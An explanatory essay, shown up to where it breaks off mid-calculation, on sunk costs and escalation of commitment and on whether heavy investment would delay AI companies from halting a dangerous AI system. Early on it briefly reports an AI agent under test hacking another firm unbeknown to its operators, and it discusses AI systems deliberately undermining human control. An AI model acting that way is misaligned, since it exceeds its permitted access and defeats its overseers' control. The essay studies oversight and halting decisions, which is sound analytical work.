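# Escalation of commitment, sunk costs and the decision to halt AI in a crisis

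## Sunk costs, escalation of commitment and the question about AI

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after clear signs that it is failing. Psychologists, economists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s in settings including bank lending, hiring and professional basketball. One suspected cause is the money, time or effort that people have already put in, which economists call sunk costs if they cannot be recovered. According to standard economic theory, sunk costs should not affect later decisions, but people often find them hard to ignore.

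The tendency matters for artificial intelligence because companies are investing so much in it. West (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expect capital spending of about $700 billion in 2026. Suppose an AI system became dangerous and the safest response was to stop training and running it altogether. Would the people in charge hesitate because of what they had spent on it, and try something milder first? Answering that requires distinguishing between ideas that people often lump together as "throwing good money after bad".

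### Sunk costs and the costs that still count

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that nobody can recover. Past spending is often only partly sunk. In *Marginal Values and Economic Decisions*, a chapter of an economics textbook, Heyne (1994) imagines a couple who pay $250,000 for a lakeside home, discover that the lake stinks, and find that the best offer for the house is $60,000. Their sunk cost is $190,000. They could recover the other $60,000 by selling, so forgoing it is a cost of staying. Heyne advises them to ask whether they would buy the house today for $60,000, knowing about the smell, and to sell if they would not.

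An avoidable cost is a future cost that someone will incur only by choosing a given option, such as the wages needed to finish a building or the electricity needed to run a data center. Forgone revenue is future income lost by stopping, such as the subscription fees a company would lose by switching off an AI model. People tend to cite forgone revenue together with sunk costs when they explain why a project is too expensive to cancel, but of the two, only forgone revenue should affect the decision.

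Suppose a company has spent $60 million building a desalination plant and needs another $40 million to finish it. A cheaper rival has opened nearby, so the company now expects the finished plant to earn only $30 million over its life, after running costs. If it stops today, it can sell the site for $5 million.

| $ million | Finish | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | −60 | −60 |
| Cost to complete | −40 | 0 |
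| Future income | +30 | 0 |
| Sale of the site | 0 | +5 |
| Total | −70 | −55 |

Stopping leaves the company $15 million better off. The $60 million already spent appears in both columns, so it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other, leaving 30 − 40 − 5 = −15. The difference would be the same if the company had spent $6 million or $600 million so far.

The same calculation can favour finishing. If the expected income were $50 million, finishing would leave the company $5 million better off than stopping, even though the project as a whole would lose $50 million. The company would regret starting the project but should still finish it. Contracts can also make finishing the better choice. Suppose the expected income is $30 million again, but the company has signed an unbreakable contract for half of the remaining work. It will pay that $20 million either way, so only the other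 $20 million is avoidable, and finishing comes out ahead by 30 − 20 − 5 = $5 million.

The general rule is to count only the consequences that are still in the future when the decision is made. Before the company broke ground, the whole $100 million was avoidable, so it belonged in the calculation. Governments have written this rule into their procedures. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, requires officials to leave sunk costs out of an appraisal. They should still consider what else they could do with things already paid for, such as selling them, which is why the $5 million for the site counts.

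Future consequences include more than cash. Heyne's couple might keep paying the mortgage on a house they had abandoned, because defaulting would ruin their credit and reputation, which they will need later. An observer could mistake this for an inability to let go of a bad purchase.

### What escalation is and what it is not

The sunk-cost effect occurs when past spending itself makes people more willing to continue, with future costs and benefits held equal. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates it with a story adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. Two friends have tickets to a football game. One won his in a radio contest, and the other paid $12. When a blizzard begins, the contest winner decides the game isn't worth the misery, but his friend wants to go so as not to waste the $12. Both would watch the same game in the same storm, and the $12 is gone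 whether or not the friend goes.

Escalation of commitment is a broader idea because it describes what people do without specifying why. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) lists three features of an escalation situation: someone has put resources into an initial choice, learns that it is going badly, and can then continue or withdraw. Despite the name, continuing at the same level of commitment also counts as escalation.

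Past spending is one of several possible reasons for carrying on. Jackson, Howes and colleagues (2018), in *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, list overconfidence, the embarrassment of admitting failure, organisational or political barriers, and self-justification, which means continuing in order to show oneself or others that the original decision was right. They conclude that one has to examine the reasons for continuing before attributing the decision to sunk costs.

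A US Senate debate shows how hard it can be to tell sunk-cost reasoning from other motives. In November 1981 Congress was reviewing funds for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal that runs through Alabama and other states. Senator Denton of Alabama argued that ending a project with $1.1 billion already invested would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars." This is plainly sunk-cost reasoning, and Arkes and Blumer quote it as an example, but they also grant that the project's supporters may have had other motives. A senator who wanted a canal for his state would have voted the same way, and might well have given the same speech.

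The sunk-cost effect can also appear where nothing has failed. Someone who wears the more expensive of two coats because of its price, even though the cheaper one is warmer, is letting past spending decide, but they are not escalating their commitment to a failing project.

Ordinary persistence is hard to distinguish from escalation, partly because researchers disagree about whether escalation has to be a mistake. Kelly and Milkman's encyclopedia entry, *Escalation of Commitment*, reserves the term for cases where objective evidence shows that investing further is unwise. It accepts that putting more into a failing investment is often the best thing to do. The definition that Dhanda and colleagues use requires only that the person continues as results get worse. This looser definition suits emergencies better, because outsiders can see that a company carried on after a warning long before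 they can establish whether it was right to. But showing that a company escalated in this sense does not show that stopping would have been better.

A person waiting for a bus, a standard example in the research, can have both good and bad reasons to persist. After half an hour, they may stay because calling a taxi would mean that the half hour was wasted. But the bus may also be closer than it was half an hour ago, which is a good reason to stay. Persisting too long is also only one possible error. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* also describes the opposite error, abandoning a successful course too early. In AI, an example would be a company shutting down a useful system over a false alarm.

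Military and diplomatic writers use "escalation" to mean raising the level of force or threat in a conflict. This is different from escalation of commitment, and either can occur without the other. A company can escalate its commitment to a bad product, for example, without facing any opponent. The two senses can be confused in writing about AI emergencies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends "escalatory" measures against an AI system that is deliberately undermining human control, starting with closer monitoring and isolation and rising to the shutdown of computer networks and power supplies. An operator who takes these measures is committing less and less to keeping the AI running. Commitment researchers call this de-escalation, which means reducing or ending commitment to a failing course of action.

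Research on escalation of commitment and sunk costs began along two lines. The line in organisational psychology began with Barry Staw's 1976 study of whether people put more money into a failing choice when they had made that choice themselves. Judgment researchers, who look for systematic departures from economists' rules, took up the subject through Thaler's 1980 work on consumer choice and Arkes and Blumer's 1985 experiments.

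### Partial measures and a full halt

The desalination company could only finish or stop, but an AI company in an emergency can also choose among many partial measures, which restrict AI training or use but leave much of it running. For example, it might cut one model off from the internet, remove its ability to run code, limit it to a few vetted customers, or hold back a new version while still selling the old ones.

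OpenAI took a step of this kind in August 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the company slowed but did not stop its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The month before, an AI agent under test had hacked another AI firm without OpenAI's officials being aware of it.

A full halt means stopping all training and operation of the AI systems in question until it is judged safe to resume. A company that called one would stop its training runs, cut off its customers and switch off the AI agents that its own staff rely on. Which systems a full halt covers depends on the danger. Stopping all training and use of one model is a full halt if the fault lies in that model alone, but only a partial measure if every model the company has built by the same method may share the fault.

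*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes how an operator should respond when a deployed model's capabilities or autonomy have outgrown its safeguards. If someone catches the mismatch in time, the operator may either strengthen the safeguards or confine the model to what the existing ones can handle. If the model has already run beyond its safeguards and losses have followed, the operator must halt it, audit everything it did in that period, repair the harm, and validate the safeguards against the abilities it has actually shown before running it again. The milder response is allowed only in the first case, and the size of the investment does not affect which case applies.

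Some responses are more drastic than a full halt. The most severe of Gruetzemacher's three classes of response includes shutting down power and industrial production, and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. An operator that switches off its own systems early enough burdens everyone else far less.

### The argument in four premises

More exactly, the claim about AI is that in an emergency that called for a full halt, past investment would lead company heads and governments to choose partial measures and put off the halt for longer than the future consequences justified. The argument for this claim has four premises.

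1. Heavy past spending makes decision-makers persist longer than future costs and benefits warrant.
2. This holds for leaders who face danger and time pressure.
3. Investment in AI is of the kind that triggers it.
4. The persistence would take the form of mild measures tried before a full halt.

Each of these could be false even if the others are true. An effect found in student questionnaires might be too weak to influence a board of directors. People in physical danger might drop an expensive plan at once. AI companies might be motivated far more by future income than by past spending, in which case the sunk-cost effect would have little to do with their choices. And leaders who did persist might deny that anything was wrong and take no measures at all.

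The hardest part of the claim to establish is that past spending causes the delay. A clean test would compare two companies that run identical models, with the same expected income, the same danger and the same cost of shutting down, where one spent $20 billion developing its model and the other bought its copy for $1 billion from a bankrupt competitor. If the claim is right, the company that spent $20 billion will tend to halt later. If both wait equally long to protect the same future income, they may both be making a terrible mistake, but the sunk-cost effect does not explain it. In practice, the companies that have spent the most on AI usually also expect to earn the most from it, so a slow response from one of them would fit either explanation. The OpenAI slowdown is ambiguous in the same way, and slowing down may also have been the right response.

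The argument also assumes that a dangerous system could do more harm, or become harder to stop, while its operators tried milder measures.

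## Experiments on whether money already spent changes decisions

To test the first premise, that heavy past spending makes people persist too long, an experimenter has to vary how much people have spent while keeping their future prospects the same, which is hard to do. The best-known attempt is still Arkes and Blumer's 1985 paper, which reported ten experiments. Nine were questionnaires for college students, and one took place at a theatre box office.

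### Theatre tickets and a radar-evading plane

The theatre experiment used real purchases. The first 60 people to buy a season ticket for Ohio University Theater's 1982–83 season paid $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8. The seller had put the three kinds of ticket in random order beforehand and described the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who had bought as couples, because partners with different discounts would have decided together whether to go. They collected the colour-coded stubs after each of the ten plays. Subscribers could bring guests, so the figures below are averages of tickets used rather than plays seen.

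| Price paid | Subscribers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about a quarter more tickets than people in either discounted group. All of them had tickets to the same plays, and the random pricing should have evened out how much each group liked the theatre. A $2 discount gave a buyer only about six cents extra a week to spend on other entertainment, which is unlikely to explain the difference. In the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed significantly.

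This experiment is cleverly designed, but its result is more fragile than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people. Both first-half differences were statistically significant at the usual 5% level on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction, but would not have been on the more common two-tailed test. When Arkes and Blumer analysed the whole season together, they found that attendance fell significantly from the first half to the second, but that price had no significant effect.

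"The Psychology of Sunk Cost" (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes a questionnaire in which students imagined that they were president of an airline company. In one version, the company had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90% complete when another firm began selling a radar-evading plane that was faster and far more economical. Asked whether the company should spend the last 10% of its research funds on finishing its own plane, 41 of 48 students (85%) said yes. Other students read a version in which the company had spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee suggested using the last $1 million of the research funds to build one, with the same superior rival already on sale. Only 10 of 60 (17%) said yes.

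Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups of students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average was 41% among students whose imaginary company had already invested and 34% among the others. Paying $1 million to finish would be a reasonable bet at 41% if a successful plane brought in more than about $2.4 million, and at 34% if it brought in more than about $2.9 million. So some students who voted to finish may have had a defensible reason, but this small difference in optimism can hardly explain such a large difference in votes. Wanting to continue may also have made students more optimistic, and Arkes and Blumer could not determine from this experiment which came first.

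Another of the questionnaires is much less convincing, though it is often cited as a clean demonstration. Students imagined having bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 one to Wisconsin, then finding that both were on the same weekend. They expected to enjoy Wisconsin more and could not get a refund on either. Even so, 33 of 61 (54%) chose Michigan, apparently because it had cost more. But Arkes and Blumer also asked 86 students to imagine that a radio station had offered them either trip free, and that a travel agent had valued the trips at $100 and $50. Of these, 44 (51%) chose Michigan, though they had spent nothing on it. Perhaps they took the higher price as a sign of a better trip. If so, many of the students who had "paid" could have done the same, and their choices are weak evidence about sunk costs.

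Training in economics made no visible difference to how students answered the ski question. Arkes and Blumer gave it to 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester, and 33% chose the $100 trip, compared with 36% of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. Both figures are well below the 54% in the original experiment, so the answers vary a good deal between groups of students.

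Another question used identical products, so that a higher price could not be taken as a sign of higher quality. It asked 89 students to imagine that they had bought two identical TV dinners, one on sale for $3 and the other at the regular price of $5, and had to eat one and throw the other away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 dinner. Past spending swayed some of the students, but because the dinners were identical, they lost nothing by choosing the more expensive one.

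### Money spent or work completed

A deeper problem with the plane scenario, and with much of the research that followed, is that a project on which more has been spent is usually nearer completion. Researchers call this a confound, because the two things change together and an experiment cannot show which of them caused the result. In the first version, the company had spent $10 million, but the plane was also 90% complete.

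Arkes and Blumer recognised part of the difficulty, which was that students told nothing had been spent might have refused because a plane developed for $1 million sounded cheap and inferior. They therefore changed the employee's proposal to a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. This addressed the concern about quality but raised the cost still to be paid from $1 million to $10 million. The study still lacks a comparison with a company that has spent nothing but can get a $10 million plane for $1 million, perhaps because a bankrupt rival has left it one that is nine-tenths finished. If 85% of students would finish that plane too, the money already spent would not explain the original result.

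The same difficulty affects an often-cited 1990 experiment by Howard Garland. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) reports that participants' willingness to put money into a project rose almost linearly with the share of its budget already spent. But someone who hears that 90% of a budget is gone will naturally assume that only 10% of the work remains, and a project with less work left costs less to finish.

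Garland went on to test this with Donald Conlon. In 1993 they gave people separate information about how much had been spent on a research and development project and how complete it was. This let them describe a project that had used up most of its money and barely begun, or one that was almost done and had cost very little. Completion seemed to drive people to continue. Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, repeated the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Completion again strongly influenced whether they intended to invest, and there was no sign of the typical sunk-cost effect.

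These results are a serious problem for the first premise, especially because bank managers resemble company leaders more closely than undergraduates do. But they do not show that people ignore sunk costs in every setting. In one of Arkes and Blumer's scenarios, past spending seems to have made people turn down a bargain even though there was nothing left to complete. The owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000, either on a new printing press or on delivery trucks, when a bankrupt competitor offers a press for $10,000 that would run 50% faster than the owner's present one at about half the cost. Of the students who had bought trucks, 77% took the offer. Of those who had just bought a press, 53% did, and some of the others explained that they already had a good, expensive one. Arkes and Blumer got the same result after changing the story so that the absolute speeds matched as well.

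Being close to finishing a project can be a good reason to continue, and past spending can indicate how much remains. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical online review of the research, quotes McAfee and colleagues (2007) on this point. They argue that the amount already invested matters to a rational investor unless the next bit of investment always has exactly the same chance of completing the project, however much has been spent without completing it.

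Suppose a key is in one of ten boxes and opening each box costs $1. The first box has a one-in-ten chance of containing the key, but after nine empty boxes, the last one must contain it, so someone who has spent $9 has a better reason to open another box than someone who has spent nothing. Someone rolling a die until it lands on six has a one-in-six chance on every roll, however many they have already made. In an unexplored oil field, each dry well makes it more likely that there is no oil at all, so heavy past spending may be a reason to stop. People who have learned from projects like the first may persist out of habit in projects like the other two.

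Experiments that gave participants separate information on spending and completion suggest that a project's stage may predict delay in halting it better than its cost so far. A company that is nine-tenths of the way through training a model might therefore be reluctant to stop, whether the run had cost $10 million or $10 billion. Switching off a model that already serves customers leaves nothing unfinished, so the desire to finish should be weaker there.

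### Experiments that found little effect or the reverse

Economists have looked for the effect in games with real stakes. In *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy*, Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007) had people dig for treasure on a series of islands in a computer game. Players could keep digging where they were or pay to move to another island, at a price that was sometimes high and sometimes low. If sunk costs affect decisions, players should have stayed longer on islands that had been expensive to reach. Paying more for the move did not bring players closer to finishing anything, so the game also avoided the completion problem.

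Friedman and colleagues varied eleven features of the game to find what makes the sunk cost effect strong or weak. These included the visual display and whether players learned the value of an island's treasure on arrival or had to discover it by trial and error. The effect stayed surprisingly small under almost all conditions, and the psychological triggers they tried made little difference.

People can practise in a treasure game, which may be part of the reason. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* lists seven studies, including this one, in which the effect weakened or disappeared once participants could learn from experience. The essay uses them to argue that much apparent sunk-cost behaviour is a sensible way of learning about an unfamiliar task. Even if that is right, it offers limited reassurance about an AI emergency, because the head of a company facing a dangerous AI system for the first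 time would have had no earlier rounds in which to learn when to stop.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022), found the opposite effect. After an initial investment, participants decided whether to invest more to continue the project. The larger the initial investment, the less likely they were to continue. The researchers also used traditional hypothetical scenarios, which produced the usual sunk-cost effect. The reversal in the investment task appeared even among people who had shown a strong sunk-cost effect in the scenarios.

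The participants gave the usual answers to the familiar questions but behaved differently in the investment task, which makes it harder to argue that the reversal arose because they were unusually careful with money. Negrini and colleagues think that aversion to risk and to losses can explain it, since someone who has just put a large sum at stake may be reluctant to stake more. It is hard to know whether this would carry over to an AI company, because its head is mostly risking other people's money and stopping might cost the company more than carrying on.

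In 1995, Chip Heath described another way that past spending can make people stop. People often set a mental budget, such as the most they will spend on repairing a car, and keep track of what they have used. Heath found that once the budget was used up, they could quit even when further spending would pay off. If the directors of the desalination company had set a fixed limit of $60 million on the plant, they would have refused to exceed it even when the plant's expected income made finishing the better choice. Roth and colleagues list several studies of mental and financial budgets in which sunk costs led people to reduce their commitment in this way.

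Past spending can also distort business decisions through prices. *Mnemonomics*, an economics paper on sunk costs and memory, describes companies that spread what they have already spent over the price of each product. As a result, they charge too much, sell too little and produce less than they should. The paper calls this the pro-rata fallacy and notes that researchers have documented it less thoroughly than the tendency to carry on with a project because of money already spent. It also suggests why sensible people might consider past costs. An investor who has forgotten a project's original forecast can use the amount spent on it as a substitute for that memory.

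Past spending can push people towards continuing or stopping. The mental-budget findings imply that a company that had set a firm limit on spending for an AI model might be quicker to give up on the model after passing that limit. This would not apply to a company that raised new money whenever it ran short, because it would have no such limit.

### What the experiments show when combined

Because the results conflict, a meta-analysis, which pools many studies statistically, should give a better idea of the typical effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (Wang and Keil, 2005) combined 20 experiments and reported a large effect. The effect varied between experiments by more than chance differences between participants could explain, and it was stronger in experiments about information technology (IT) projects. AI development is presumably more like an IT project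 than a personal purchase such as a ski trip, but these were laboratory experiments.

Roth and colleagues searched for experiments from 1976 to 2013 that varied how much money people had already spent, and obtained 100 comparisons from about 45 studies. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The overall effect was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.63. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means that the average person in the group that had spent more is more inclined to continue than about 69% of the group that had spent less.

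Lowering that average to 0.2 would take 148 more comparisons that showed no effect, so the overall result is unlikely to come from chance findings in a few experiments. It matters more which kinds of decisions and people produced it.

Roth and colleagues separate decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. The second kind is much closer to what an AI company would face, at least while it was still training a model. The average effect was 0.58 for use and 0.44 for continuing a project, a difference small enough to be chance. But the project decisions conceal a sharp divide:

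| Decisions on continuing a project | Comparisons | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 46 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| Non-students | 12 | −0.21 | −0.68 to 0.26 |

Among people who were not students, the average effect was slightly negative, meaning that past spending made them a little less willing to continue. With only 12 comparisons, the true effect could be zero or modestly positive. When Roth and colleagues accounted for several differences between the studies at once, such as whether a researcher had supervised the participants, the gap between students and others was no longer statistically significant. Even so, these figures are not good evidence that experienced managers show the effect. Only three of the project samples were of non-students familiar with economic decisions, the people whose behaviour matters most here.

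Familiarity with economics did not clearly protect people from the sunk cost effect. In project decisions, people with a business background showed an average effect of 0.17, compared with 0.64 for others, but the difference was not statistically reliable. In decisions about using things already paid for, a business background made almost no difference. This fits Arkes and Blumer's finding that students who had just learned about sunk costs answered the ski question much like everyone else.

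Time had opposite effects on the two kinds of decision. In decisions about use, the sunk-cost effect was strong soon after payment (0.89) and much weaker later (below 0.3), as with the theatre subscribers whose attendance evened out in the second half of the season. In decisions about projects, there was no effect soon after the first investment but a large one (0.71) after a long time had passed. The second pattern is worrying for AI companies, which have been building up their investments for years. But Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the passing of time from the further funding, effort and other things that accumulate during a project.

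Pooling the studies also leaves money spent confounded with closeness to completion. Roth and colleagues state that their figures are net effects that may include influences other than sunk costs, especially in decisions about projects. If participants were told that a project had already cost a lot and was nearly finished, the study's whole effect went into the average. Combining such studies gives a more precise estimate of the joint effect of money and completion, but does not show how much of it is due to money.

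### Whether larger sums have a larger effect

The pooled research does not show whether spending a thousand times as much makes people much more reluctant to stop, which matters because the argument about AI depends on the size of the investment. Roth and colleagues did not test whether the amount spent changed the strength of the effect. When a study had compared several levels of spending, they usually merged them into a single comparison between more and less.

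Studies disagree on whether spending more makes people more likely to continue. In Garland's 1990 experiment, willingness to continue rose steadily with the share of the budget spent, but the projects were probably also closer to completion. In the theatre experiment, people who had saved $7 used almost exactly as many tickets in the first half of the season as people who had saved $2, as if having any discount mattered more than its size. In the treasure game, a costly voyage had little more influence than a cheap one, and in the two-stage investment task of Negrini and colleagues, larger sums made people more willing to stop.

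Bornstein and Chapman (1995) use the example of cello lessons, which someone should be more likely to continue after paying $1,000 for the cello than after paying $100 or nothing. They cite experiments that support this prediction, but some researchers think the absolute amount is the wrong measure. Losing $1,000 means more to someone with $2,000 than to someone with $2 million, and in a 1991 study by Garland and Newport, which Bornstein and Chapman also cite, the absolute amount mattered less than the cost relative to a person's resources.

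If this holds for companies, the spending totals reported in the news are a poor guide to which AI developers would find it hardest to stop. A start-up that had put nearly all its capital into one model might be more affected than a technology giant that had spent ten times as much out of its profits. Nobody has tested this with such large sums, and it would be rash to apply results from experiments on theatre tickets and imaginary research budgets to the $700 billion that four companies expect to spend in one year.

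### From questionnaires to company boards

Most of these experiments measured students' answers to questions about invented situations. Of the 62 comparisons on project decisions that Roth and colleagues pooled, 58 came from such scenarios. The students had nothing to lose by a wrong answer, and no investors or colleagues to face afterwards. A company head would have more reason to think carefully but also more reason to defend the investment, so the effect is not necessarily weaker outside the laboratory. Field tests with real purchases have given mixed results too.

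Answers to different sunk-cost questions may not reflect a stable habit. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a 1993 study in which Baron and colleagues put two such questions to children aged 5 to 12. A child's answer to one only weakly predicted the same child's answer to the other, with a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation might be higher among adults, but the result is a reason for caution about predicting how someone will behave in an emergency from people's choices about TV dinners.

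Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, found that past spending influenced people less when continuing would hurt someone else. Continuing to run a dangerous AI system is such a case if the people in charge believe it is dangerous. If they doubt the warning, they may not see themselves as choosing between their investment and other people's safety.

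The first premise therefore has some support, but less than the fame of the sunk-cost effect would suggest. Past spending changes some people's choices, most clearly when the stakes are low or the options are about equally good. The experiments do not establish that heavy spending leads experienced decision-makers to override strong reasons to stop, and those that separate the effect of money spent from the effect of being close to completion are evidence against it. Leaders in an AI emergency could still find the options about equally good if the evidence of danger were ambiguous and halting had serious downsides. Even a modest effect of past spending might then be enough to delay a halt.

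## Why decision-makers escalate: responsibility, loss framing and reputation

A company head might continue a failing project because she chose it herself, because stopping would make a possible loss certain, or because stopping would show her board that she had chosen badly. Who will delay depends on the motive. For example, if leaders delay because they made the original choice, we would expect a newly appointed head of an AI company to halt a dangerous model sooner than its founder would.

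### Staw's experiment on personal responsibility

In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw kept past spending the same but varied who had decided on it. He asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make investment decisions for an imaginary company that had once been successful but whose earnings were falling. Its directors had decided to put an extra $10 million into research and development in one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products.

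In half of the experiment, students were personally responsible for the first decision. They read ten years of sales and profit figures, chose one division to receive the whole $10 million, and briefly explained their choice. The scenario then moved forward five years. Some of these students learned that their division had returned to profit while the other had sunk further into loss, and the rest learned the reverse. Both groups then divided another $20 million between the divisions in any proportion they liked. The remaining students made only this second decision. They read that another financial officer had chosen where the first $10 million went, and they saw the same good or bad results.

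Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million students gave to the division that had received the original $10 million. Students who had chosen that division themselves gave it an average of 64.8% (about $13 million) after bad results, but only 46.0% (about $9.2 million) after good results. The gap was smaller among students who had inherited the choice. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two gaps in fewer than 2% of such experiments.

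The company had spent $10 million in every version, so the experiment did not test the effect of spending more. It therefore supports the first premise of the argument about AI only indirectly. If responsibility is what matters, someone who had approved a small investment might defend it as stubbornly as someone who had approved a huge one.

Staw explained the result as self-justification. The idea comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs conflict and try to reduce the conflict. Someone who thinks of himself as a good judge of investments, and then learns that his investment is failing, can either admit the mistake or put in more money, hoping that the division will recover and prove him right. A student who inherited the investment has no mistake to admit. Self-justification should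 therefore make responsibility matter most after bad results, which is what Staw found.

In 1992 the psychologist Joel Brockner reviewed the evidence for self-justification, the theory that people escalate because they are unwilling to admit that they have spent resources in vain. He concluded that it accounted for at least part of escalation. He found little evidence that any rival theory should replace it, though he expected that combining it with some of them would give a more complete explanation.

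Staw's experiment does not show which of the students' decisions were mistakes, however. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, point out that the students lacked the information to work out which division would earn more from the new money, so they could have justified investing in either. A struggling division might have needed the money more, and research often takes longer than five years to pay off. This criticism does not explain why students who had made the first choice behaved differently from those who had not.

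### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce Staw's result. Singer and Singer (1986) tested only the condition in which Staw had seen the most escalation. Participants chose a division and then learned that it had done badly. Depending on their personalities, they either cut the division's funding or split the money about equally. Armstrong and colleagues report that 96 participants in the Singers' work gave the failing division an average of 46% of the money, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment.

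Armstrong and colleagues used case materials that Staw had given them, but replaced research and development with advertising or product design. All 365 participants, some of them MBA students with considerable work experience, made the first choice themselves. Across seven comparisons, participants gave an average of 54.1% of the new money to their original division after bad results and 55.2% after good results. Many said they needed more information, including 61% of those who decided about product design.

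Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers reported another failed replication in *Economics and Business Review* (2021). Their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more to whichever division was doing better, and it made no difference who had chosen it first. People who were good with numbers, or less prone to accept an intuitive wrong answer, were no less likely to escalate. But the researchers left out the step in which responsible participants explained their first choice, because writing an explanation might improve memory of the case. Leaving it out may also have weakened the desire to defend the choice.

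Dhanda and colleagues had more success when they ran Staw's experiment with 400 American adults recruited online. These are the average amounts, out of $20 million, that participants gave to the division that had received the first investment:

| | Chose the division themselves | Inherited the choice |
|---|---|---|
| After good results | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| After bad results | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

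Participants who had chosen the division gave it more money, and the effect (Cohen's d = 0.41) was close in size to Staw's (0.49). But bad results made people give less, the opposite of what Staw had found. Even those who had chosen the failing division gave most of the new money to its rival. People who had chosen the division gave it $2.47 million more than others did after good results and $1.42 million more after bad ones, so there was no sign that people became especially attached to their choice when it failed.

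Dhanda and colleagues treat the effect of responsibility as support for self-justification. That seems generous, because the effect was at least as large when the earlier choice had succeeded and there was nothing to excuse. A simpler explanation is that people who choose a division are more likely to like it than people who inherit one.

Suppose everyone who likes the consumer division gives it $12 million and everyone who prefers the other division gives it $8 million, regardless of who made the first choice. People who chose the consumer division themselves will average about $12 million. If half of the people who inherited that choice would have made it too, their group will average $10 million. The first group will appear more committed by $2 million, even though nobody is defending a past decision.

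In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009, *Preference-based escalation*) found that responsible participants favoured the chosen course more strongly, and that those who favoured it invested more and persisted longer. Once the researchers took these preferences into account, responsibility had no further effect. Participants who had inherited a choice they agreed with behaved much like those who had made it. This is the strongest evidence against reading Staw's result as self-justification, because preference explains the effect of responsibility in the replications that find one.

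Responsibility may also make people expect more regret whichever choice they make. In another of Dhanda and colleagues' experiments, 568 people imagined a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive in time. Some had made the bet themselves and others had taken it over from a friend, but the two groups were about equally willing to continue. Among people who would find out about the bus whatever they decided, those who had made the bet expected more regret both if they withdrew and the bus came and if they continued and it did not. The head of an AI company might likewise dread both a needless halt and a disaster she could have prevented.

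Self-justification might also bias people's search for information. Conlon and Parks reported in 1987 that people who had suffered a loss were more concerned with explaining the result than people who had succeeded. But in three experiments, including a much larger repetition of the 1987 study, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2011) found no bias in what people looked for. People might still interpret the information they find in a self-serving way.

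Escalation can also happen without personal responsibility. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reports that in a test of 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary. Arkes and Blumer had found only moderate support for the idea that personal involvement strengthens the sunk-cost effect. Self-justification may well influence some leaders, but the evidence for it is weaker now than when Brockner reviewed it.

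### Losses and the reference point

In 1986 Glen Whyte proposed an explanation that does not depend on anyone's self-image. He drew on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they had before making an investment, instead of considering their total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version gives a formula for the subjective value v of gaining or losing an amount x:

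- For a gain, v = x^0.88.
- For a loss, v = −2.25 × x^0.88.

They estimated these numbers from students' choices between gambles. The 2.25 means that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Because the exponent of 0.88 is less than 1, each further dollar matters a little less than the one before. Losing the first $20 feels worse than seeing a loss grow from $100 to $120, because subjective value falls by 31.4 in the first case and 22.5 in the second.

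Suppose a company has already lost $100 million on a project. If it stops, the loss stays at $100 million. If it continues, there is a 16% chance that it will recover everything and an 84% chance that it will end up $120 million down. The average result of continuing is a loss of 0.84 × 120 = $100.8 million, so stopping is slightly better. But a manager who counts from before the investment will evaluate the options like this, with amounts in millions:

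- Stop: −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5
- Continue: 0.84 × (−2.25 × 120^0.88) = −127.7

Continuing feels better, because the extra $20 million adds relatively little to the pain of having lost $100 million, while recovering everything would remove that pain completely. If the manager instead counts from today's position, the $100 million is no longer part of the calculation. Stopping has a value of 0. Continuing offers a 16% chance of gaining $100 million and an 84% chance of losing $20 million:

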